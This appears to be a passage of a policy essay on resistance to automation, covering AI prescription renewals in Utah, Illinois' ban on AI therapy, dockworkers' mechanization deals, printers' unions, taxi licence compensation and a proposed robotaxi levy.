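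The staged review also uses small samples. If 250 renewals in a class of drug pass without a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be 1.2%. After that, doctors check one renewal in ten. If the AI made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 renewals and handled 10,000, it would put ten patients at risk, and doctors would expect to see one of those cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a spring status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic did its own analyses of the cases in which doctors disagreed with the AI and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure that later.

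The safety evidence is weak and neither proves nor refutes the board's objection. The members had good reason to complain that nobody consulted them. Their demand for an immediate suspension was harder to justify while a doctor was approving every renewal, and would be easier to justify in the later stages. They also compared the AI with an ideal renewal. A fair comparison would take into account that busy practices often approve refills without seeing the patient, and that some patients run out of medicine while they wait.

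If doctors had to review every renewal permanently, the service would probably end. A doctor paid $150 an hour costs $2.50 a minute, so the $4 fee would cover about a minute and a half of the doctor's time and leave nothing for other costs.

The pilots may also conflict with federal law, which a state cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

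### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois chose to prohibit AI therapy instead of testing it. In August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for notes. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make treatment decisions on its own or detect a client's emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the bill, as did the state department that licenses therapists and now enforces the act.

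Supporters could cite real harms, including chatbots that encouraged people in crisis. But the best trial evidence is more favourable to AI than the law is. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot built for the purpose. Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than those of people on the waiting list. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff read the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot.

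This is some evidence that AI therapy helps patients under supervision, but almost none that it is safe without supervision. The social workers were right that unsupervised AI therapy was unproven. However, the act sets no performance standard, so it would keep out even a chatbot that had been shown to be safe and effective. It may also leave much of the danger in place. A company that designs a chatbot for patients and says so breaks the law, but people can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy.

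Many voters might want the rule even if the machine were better. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 Americans about AI doing the work of 940 occupations. With the AI of the time, respondents supported automating 30% of them. When asked to consider an AI that outperformed people at lower cost, they supported automating 58%. But for 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, people found automation morally wrong however well the AI performed.

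Most resistance should therefore fade as machines improve, which would hurt professions that rely on doubts about the machines' performance. Support for therapists seems more durable. But each occupation in the survey received only about 25 ratings, and people may feel differently about an imaginary superior machine than about one that has helped a friend. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations the public protects tend to pay more, so public sentiment won't necessarily protect the workers who most need their jobs. Someone who finds AI therapy repugnant can see a human therapist, but that repugnance isn't enough to justify stopping a neighbour who can't afford one from using the machine.

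### Online eye tests

Optometrists won a similar law against a much simpler product. From 2015 the Chicago company Opternative, later renamed Visibly, let people test their sight with a computer and a phone. An ophthalmologist then reviewed the answers and signed a prescription for glasses or contact lenses. In 2016 South Carolina's legislature passed a bill barring eye doctors from writing such prescriptions based solely on an automated test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, saying it would stifle competition for one industry's benefit, but legislators overrode the veto.

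The optometrists' medical argument was that an eye examination can also reveal diseases such as glaucoma, which often has no early symptoms, and that people who renew their glasses online may skip the examination. That is a fair point, but it supports requiring a full examination every couple of years, much as Doctronic's patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals, rather than banning the online test in between. Many optometrists also sell glasses, and a customer with an online prescription has less reason to visit their shops.

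Opternative had published little evidence that its test was accurate. In 2017 the FDA warned it that it was selling a medical device without clearance, and the company later withdrew the test. In 2022 the FDA cleared a narrower version, which measures how sharply a person sees and leaves the prescription to an eye doctor. The optometrists were right that the evidence was weak, and the FDA responded by asking for better evidence. The South Carolina law would block the test however good the evidence was. Opternative sued over the law in 2016, and five years later the state's courts were still deciding whether it had the right to sue.

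### What a licence is for

South Carolina's rule stopped a service in which a licensed doctor had already signed the prescription, so it is hard to say what the rule protected. AI raises the same difficulty for licences generally. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that a licence certifies human judgment because good judgment used to be scarce. AI can now produce competent-looking judgment for almost nothing. The limited number of licence holders still keeps the price up, so a growing part of the fee becomes economic rent, much as the cap on taxis made taxi permits very valuable.

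Lovén thinks AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible answers faster than the effort of checking them, so reliable checking becomes scarce. Someone who accepts this could still want licences, but for different work. Lovén suggests credentials for supervising a particular AI process, much as pilots need a separate rating for each type of aircraft, or credentials that make the holder strictly liable for whatever the AI produces under their signature.

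A licence also establishes who is responsible for a mistake, which for a prescription is normally the doctor who signs it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI carries the same responsibility. An injured patient needs somebody to sue, and a board can take away a doctor's licence but has no equivalent power over a program.

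This is a good reason to make somebody liable, but not to require a doctor for every decision. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, and a state could require one of every such company. Insurance would also provide a rough test of safety. Suppose a harmful renewal leads to $100,000 in damages. If the AI causes one in every 100,000 renewals, the liability averages $1 per renewal, which a $4 fee can cover. If it causes one in 10,000, the liability averages $10, and the service loses money. The test works only if patients notice the harm and can trace it to the renewal, which is often difficult with a drug taken for years. The insurer also has to be able to pay, since a young company may have few assets.

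Another argument for keeping professionals at work is that someone has to be able to check the AI's work. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) points out that checking requires the expertise that comes from having done the work. Each employer saves money by giving junior tasks to AI and hiring experts whom others have trained, but if every employer does this, there will eventually be too few experts to check anything. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, with expertise as the collective good.

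Lovett presents the decline of whole professions as a prediction, not an observation. There is better evidence that individuals lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the same doctors worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth that might turn cancerous had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, but the drop is large. Lovett also assumes that AI will keep needing human checkers, and accepts that the problem would change if AI became reliable enough to work alone.

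Even if Lovett is right, doctors could keep their skills without being involved in every case. They could do a fixed share of their work without AI, perhaps one session in ten. Patients in those sessions would be at greater risk, because a doctor working alone may miss growths that the AI would have caught.

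## How blocks end: buy-outs, new entrants and override

A block on a new technology usually ends when someone pays the people who stand to lose from the technology to stop blocking it, a rival gets around the block, or a higher authority overrides it. Payment makes sense only when those who want the technology need the losers' consent. Pacific coast shipping companies needed the dockworkers' consent and paid for it in 1960, but building owners did not need consent from elevator operators, nor did Uber need it from taxi owners.

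### Going round a rule or over it

A rival can get round a block if the rule covers only one way of doing a job and customers will accept another. Uber got round the taxi medallion system by offering booked rides. Containers similarly took work from dockworkers, because warehouse workers, many of them Teamsters, could pack them miles from the pier where dockworkers had once loaded the same goods piece by piece. Such rivals don't have to negotiate with the people who lose out, who get no compensation unless a government steps in later.

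Only a body with power over the rule can override it, and the people who gain from the machine need more influence there than they had where the rule was made. Congress could do this by passing the federal driverless-vehicle bills. Overriding is easiest when a government created the protection, as with a taxi licence, and works less well against a strike. In October 1971 President Nixon's administration obtained a court order that sent striking West Coast dockworkers back to work, and an 80-day injunction followed. They walked out again in January and went back for good only after the two sides reached a deal. Congress passed a law imposing arbitration, but Nixon signed it after the strike was over, as a "symbolic gesture", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*.

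A buy-out is a deal in which workers or licence holders accept a new technology in return for money, job guarantees or a share of the gains. Workers can become more willing to accept one when they might otherwise lose work to new entrants or have the change imposed on them. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), dockworkers became willing to consider a buy-out in 1957. Their union, the ILWU, saw coastal cargo moving to lorries and trains, and feared that the government might impose something worse if it held out.

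### What the employers bought in 1960

The two sides signed the deal on 18 October 1960, and it ran until July 1966. The text, in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), sets out what the union gave up:

- **Load limits.** Since 1937, a sling load had been limited to 2,100 pounds for many goods. The limit now applied only to loads that dockworkers built under the old conditions.
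- **Repeated handling.** Dockworkers had often taken cargo off the pallet it arrived on, set it on the dock and stacked it on another pallet before it went into the ship. Employers no longer had to pay for this.
- **Gang sizes.** It had been customary to assign eight men to a ship's hold, four of them resting while four worked. Four became the minimum, plus two when men unloaded cargo by hand and four when they loaded it by hand.
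- **New methods.** Employers could introduce machines, and if the union disputed the number of workers, they could use their own number until the dispute was over.

The last of these is the reverse of the East Coast contract of 2025, under which the arbitrator rules before the machine arrives.

In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. About $2 million a year backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The rest paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and lump sums of up to $7,920 for men who retired after 25 years. Employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered men because of the machines.

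The guarantee applied only if new methods had reduced the work, not if trade had slumped, and if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers could hold back up to $13,650, about one day's share of the annual payment, for each day that dockworkers stopped work in breach of the deal. The union also pledged that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". Both sides evidently knew that safety complaints could be used as a bargaining tactic, and the employers wanted a promise that they would not be.

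### A guarantee that nobody needed, until it had gone

Keesling's figures on how the work changed come from the employers' association. They include general cargo at its full weight and dry bulk cargo at one-fifth.

| Year | Cargo, million tons | Hours worked, million | Tons per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 |

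Productivity rose by 40% during the first agreement, but cargo rose by 57%, so there was more work in 1966 than in 1960. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week. The employers' money for the guarantee therefore went unspent, and in December 1966 the fund paid it out to 8,726 men, who received $1,223 each.

Part of the rise in productivity would probably have happened anyway. The economist Paul Hartman, whose work Keesling cites, estimated a gain of 32% by 1964 and thought the end of the old work rules was the main cause. Comparisons over time are rough because the mix of cargo changed, and some goods are much easier to move than others. Containers later had a larger effect than any work rule. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, a text from the Oakland Museum, puts the dock labour for one ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850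 after.

One estimate in Keesling puts the employers' net gain from the deal at $120 million, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's saving between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million. The $29 million fund was about 24% of the first sum and 15% of the second. The dockworkers also won wage increases in these years, though they might have won some of these without giving up any rules.

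In 1966 the two sides renewed the fund at $34.5 million over five years but dropped the pay guarantee. The money now went mainly to men who left. Those with 25 years' service could take $13,000 at 62, less $83.33 for every month they stayed on after qualifying, up to a maximum reduction of $3,000. The change was badly timed for those who stayed, since hours worked fell by 26% over the next four years.

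### The men the deal left out

The 1960 guarantees covered only men who were fully registered when the employers and the union signed. Two groups worked beside them without this protection. "B" men were probationary dockworkers who did regular shifts but chose from the jobs left by the fully registered "A" men. Casual workers took whatever remained, by the day.

Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, describes how this worked in San Francisco. B men paid dues but had no vote, and they had to sit in a separate part of the balcony at union meetings. They did most of the heavy work deep in the ships' holds. The cargo they moved helped create the fund, but neither they nor men who became A men after 1960 could draw on it. Weir was a former B man and a fierce critic of the union's president, Harry Bridges, who in 1963 had helped the employers expel 82 B men after secret hearings. But the wording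 of the agreement confirms that the fund excluded them.

Weir also reports, citing a union bulletin, that the dockworkers' accident rate rose by 20% in the agreement's first year, while on the East Coast it fell by half a percent. One year is weak evidence, and it is unclear how much of the rise the new rules caused. If they did cause it, the employers had paid to abolish some rules that protected workers from injury as well as rules that protected jobs. That is a reason to assess each rule separately before paying to abolish a whole set.

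Weir says 42% of the A men voted against the renewal in 1966, although the deal favoured them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) lists four large ports that rejected it: Wilmington, Portland, Seattle and Tacoma.

The number of registered dockworkers, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. The employers and the union cut the number largely by restricting recruitment, so much of the loss fell on people who never got a job on the docks and had no reason to know they had missed out. The same thing seems to happen elsewhere. *Unions and Automation Risk*, a study of data from individual workplaces, finds that automation can increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there is a union.

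### The strike of 1971

By 1970 union members had lost the work of packing and unpacking containers to warehouse employees inland. The union demanded that work and a full week's pay for everyone, whether or not there was enough to do. On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 men began the first coastwide strike in 23 years, which closed the ports for a total of 134 days.

The settlement of February 1972 brought back a pay guarantee and extended it to B men. A men were guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18. To help fund the guarantee, employers would pay $1 a ton on containers that workers outside the union had packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. But the employers' liability was capped at $5.2 million a year. At the deal's basic rate of $5 an hour, that would have paid the guarantee for a year to only about 550 A men who had no work.

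A federal board that controlled wages during the inflation of the time then cut the bargain's first-year wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and limited what the employers could spend on the guarantee. In May a federal judge struck down the container charge after freight companies that used Teamsters complained. An override can therefore cancel what workers were promised for accepting a machine and leave the machine in place. The dockworkers recovered the lost 30 cents an hour in 1974, after wage controls ended.

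### Royalties that outlive the losers

On the East Coast, container royalties date from a 1960 arbitration in New York. Employers pay a charge on containers based on weight, and much of the money goes to dockworkers as an annual payment. In 2012 the employers' alliance tried to limit these payments, which it said averaged about $15,500 per eligible worker.

A royalty avoids one weakness of the 1960 West Coast fund because it continues for as long as employers use the technology. It also gives the union a reason to want more containers and, in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, helps preserve the union's income and influence after the machine arrives. But as compensation, it goes to the wrong people. A man who lost his place on the docks in 1965 gets nothing. The yearly payment goes instead to current dockworkers, including new ones, for whom it is an economic rent because containers abolished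 the work before they were born.

Job guarantees, by contrast, protect the right people but only for a limited time. On 7 January 2016, dockworkers in Rotterdam stopped work for 24 hours over plans to automate. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, reports that after several more strikes they accepted the plans that July in return for job guarantees into 2020. Four years is long enough for an older worker to reach retirement or a younger one to look for other work, but a 35-year-old would have had three decades of work left when the guarantee ended.

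### Which unions bargain and which resist

Parker thinks that whether a union negotiates over automation or fights it depends mostly on the mix of occupations it represents. If a union represents a whole factory, a machine may threaten some members and give others lighter work or a more secure employer. A leader who fights the machine and loses will be left with members who never wanted the fight. If a union represents a single craft, the machine threatens everyone in it, and any benefits go to workers in other unions.

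He compares two American cases. Between 1954 and 1969 the AFL-CIO and its industrial unions, which organised all the trades in a factory, welcomed automation and asked for retraining, early retirement and no layoffs. Even a Teamsters official wrote in 1957 that automation "removes human drudgery". New York's newspaper printers resisted new typesetting machines from 1948 to 1974. Their union made publishers train twice as many operators as necessary, and a strike that began in December 1962 stopped the city's daily papers for 114 days. From 1965 the union had a veto over automated equipment. The Long Island Star-Journal said it could not survive without automating, and it closed after the union struck in 1968.

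The printers' resistance ended in 1974. The Daily News began to set its pages with new machines and staff from outside the union, and the other newspaper unions ignored the printers' picket line. The printers then let the publishers automate freely. In exchange, the printers got better pensions, bonuses of up to $15,000 for early retirement, and a job for life for every regular employee or substitute who stayed, even if the union never signed another contract. The deal was approved by 96.1% of those who voted. The papers had no reason to hire new printers, so the union local slowly died out.

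This is the clearest case so far of workers accepting an offer that protected them but not their union. Olson's reasoning predicts that they would accept, while Acemoglu and Robinson's predicts that they would refuse. The case does not settle which is right, because by 1974 the union could no longer stop the papers from appearing and so had little power left to defend by holding out.

Parker's theory rests mainly on these two cases. Industrial unions also tend to be larger and to have less-skilled members, which may explain some of the difference. The West Coast dockworkers don't fit the theory easily, because nearly all of them handled cargo, yet they sold their work rules in 1960. Parker allows for an exception if most members expect to keep their jobs, and the ban on layoffs gave the dockworkers that expectation. A job guarantee can evidently make a union as willing to bargain as a mixed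 membership can.

The Teamsters today represent many occupations and still oppose robotaxis. This is consistent with the theory, which requires other members to gain from the machine, because a Teamster in a grocery warehouse gets nothing when Waymo replaces a taxi driver.

### Paying for taxi licences

Licence holders are easier to compensate than workers, because the government has a list of them. New York's debt-relief programme for taxi medallion owners, which the city expanded in November 2021 after drivers went on hunger strike, concentrated on owners with loans. Participating lenders reduced a loan to $200,000. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest, and the plan capped the owner's payments at about $1,100 a month. Mohammed Hoque had owed $5,000 a month on the medallion he bought in 2014. Owners who had paid cash from their life savings got no such help.

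Australian states compensated taxi licence owners when they opened their markets to ride-hailing. Victoria gave A$100,000 for an owner's first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, although licences in Melbourne had once sold for around A$500,000. New South Wales first offered A$20,000 each for up to two licences, and years later added A$150,000 for each licence in Sydney. Both states covered some of the cost with a A$1 charge on every taxi or ride-hailing trip, so passengers who gained from the new services helped pay for the compensation. In 2024 Uber also agreed to pay A$272 million to settle a class action by people in the taxi and hire-car trades.

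These schemes mostly compensated people for an asset. Drivers who rented a cab by the shift had no licence to surrender, even if they lost more of their income than the owner did. Robotaxis would put drivers like these out of work, and most of them hold no licence that a state could buy.

### Why compensation often fails

The dockworkers' history supports the worry that a promise of payment will not last once the machines are installed. The 1966 agreement dropped their guarantee just before they needed it, and federal officials cut the one they won in 1972. The printers' deal was stronger because each man could enforce it against his employer without another contract.

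It is also hard to establish who has lost work to automation. A rideshare driver who quits in 2029 may do so because of robotaxis, a bad back or a better job, and many drivers leave every year for reasons unrelated to automation. Employers and dockworkers faced the same difficulty in 1960, when they had to separate work lost to new methods from work lost to a slump. A strict test leaves most of the people who lost work with nothing, while a loose one pays so many others that the money runs out.

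Many people who lose out to automation also have nobody who can sign a deal for them. The B men's union collected their dues but left them out of its deal. Most rideshare drivers have no union, and people whom automation will keep out of an occupation ten years from now cannot join its union today.

Politicians have rarely proposed compensation. It made up only 2.3% of the responses to AI and work in the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, and at most about 250 of the 5,317 speeches on the subject proposed it. A language model sorted the speeches, and its labels agreed well with those of human coders on a sample. The compensation category included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and a basic income, though taxes meant to discourage firms from replacing workers counted as regulation. The low share is therefore not explained by a narrow definition.

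Compensation had little support, almost all of it from left parties, which more often proposed regulation or investment. Radical-right parties, which tend to do well among workers exposed to automation, mostly described AI as an opportunity, as conservatives did. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the workers who lose out may not yet be numerous or settled enough to organise. If so, governments will start discussing compensation after the machines have arrived, when those workers have the least bargaining power.

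Money also cannot replace everything a job provides. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of their pay. That share was similar among people on high and low incomes. The question was hypothetical, and Google DeepMind supported the survey and employs its author. Still, the answers suggest that some opposition would survive a generous offer, and that such workers may value a guaranteed job above its wage.

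### What a robotaxi levy would have to raise

A charge on each robotaxi ride would work much like the Australian levy. Whether it could replace drivers' lost income depends on a few numbers:

levy per ride = (d × L × k) / (q × n)

where

- d is the number of drivers each robotaxi displaces;
- L is what each of them loses in a year;
- k is the number of years for which each gets support;
- q is the number of paid rides a robotaxi gives in a year;
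- n is the number of years for which the city collects the levy.

Suppose a robotaxi gives 20 paid rides a day, or 7,300 a year, each displaced driver loses $20,000 a year, and the city collects the levy for ten years. Leaving out interest and running costs, the city would need to charge the following amounts.

| Support for each driver | Two drivers displaced per car | Four drivers displaced per car |
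|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.55 a ride | $1.10 a ride |
| 3 years | $1.64 a ride | $3.29 a ride |
| 10 years | $5.48 a ride | $10.96 a ride |

A $1 levy on each ride would raise $73,000 per car over the ten years. If the service employees' union is right that each car replaces four drivers, each driver would get $18,250, which is less than one year's loss. Supporting four drivers for three years would cost $3.29 a ride. Passengers would notice that, but might well accept it if robotaxis were cheaper than ordinary cabs.

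Full support for the whole ten years would be much harder to justify. In this example, the four drivers used to earn $80,000 from the same 7,300 rides, or $10.96 a ride. If they found no other work, replacing that income would take a levy of the same amount. Passengers would have safer rides but no cheaper ones, because all the savings on wages would go to the former drivers. Support for a limited period would let passengers and drivers share the savings.

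Drivers would need the money in the first few years, but the levy would raise it over ten years, so the city would have to borrow or make companies pay in advance. The levy would also discourage some rides. At 1,000 miles a week, each car in the example drives about seven miles per paid ride. Based on Waymo's crash rates, every million rides that the levy shifted back to human drivers would therefore lead to one or two more crashes with serious injuries. The city could set a lower rate by also charging the levy on rides with human drivers, but that would take money from drivers who were still working.

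### Designing a deal for AI

A levy is easiest to run when the machine's output is easy to count, as with rides and containers. It would suit driverless trucks, which a state could charge by the mile. It would be much harder to apply to software that does a little of the work of many people, such as drafting a lawyer's letters or reading some of a radiologist's scans. Such software may lead an employer not to advertise a junior post, and nobody could trace that decision to a particular letter or scan.

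A transition fund could pay people according to what they earned before the machine arrived, so that nobody would have to prove why they had stopped working. The dockworkers did something similar, using a register of men on a fixed date. Ride-hailing companies know what each driver earned, so a city could pay everyone who had made more than a certain amount in the year before it admitted the first robotaxi. Some of the money would go to drivers who were about to leave anyway, but drivers without a union would get the same as those with one.

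Staged approval can protect incomes as well as safety if the stages follow the rate at which people leave the occupation. Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. About 5,100 would still be driving after three years and 3,300 after five. If each robotaxi did the work of four drivers, the city could admit 500 cars in the first year and about 1,700 by the end of the fifth without forcing anyone out. During those five years, people would drive miles that the cars could have driven more safely, and nobody new could become a driver. The city could admit the cars sooner if it compensated the drivers.

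A human-presence rule could also state when it will end. A state might require a person in every robotaxi until the company showed, with 95% confidence, that its driverless cars had fewer than half as many police-reportable crashes per mile as human drivers. The human rate in the IIHS data is 4.06 per million miles, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the cars' rate would have to be below 2.03. At Waymo's rate of 1.28, the cars would have about 19 crashes in 15 million miles, and the upper end would be 1.98. A fleet of 200 cars would need about 17 months to drive that far. A fleet no safer than the average driver would almost certainly fail the test.

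Miles driven with a person at the wheel do not show how the car behaves alone, so the state would have to exempt a small driverless fleet or accept records from other cities with similar roads. It would also need somebody other than the company or the union to count the crashes. The test has to be affordable, unlike the studies that Johnson & Johnson never completed for its sedation machine. For heavy trucks, a state would have to count serious crashes rather than deaths, which are too rare.

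Kentucky's rule for heavy trucks had an end date rather than a safety threshold. Workers can plan around a date, but the rule expires even if the trucks aren't yet safe. A threshold avoids that problem, but drivers can't predict when the crash figures will meet it. A state could let the cars run without a person once they met the threshold and begin paying the drivers on a fixed date, so that neither side would gain by disputing the crash figures. Unions would still have reason to refuse if they thought they could keep the machines out altogether, and a company would have little reason to pay if it expected Congress to let it in without paying.
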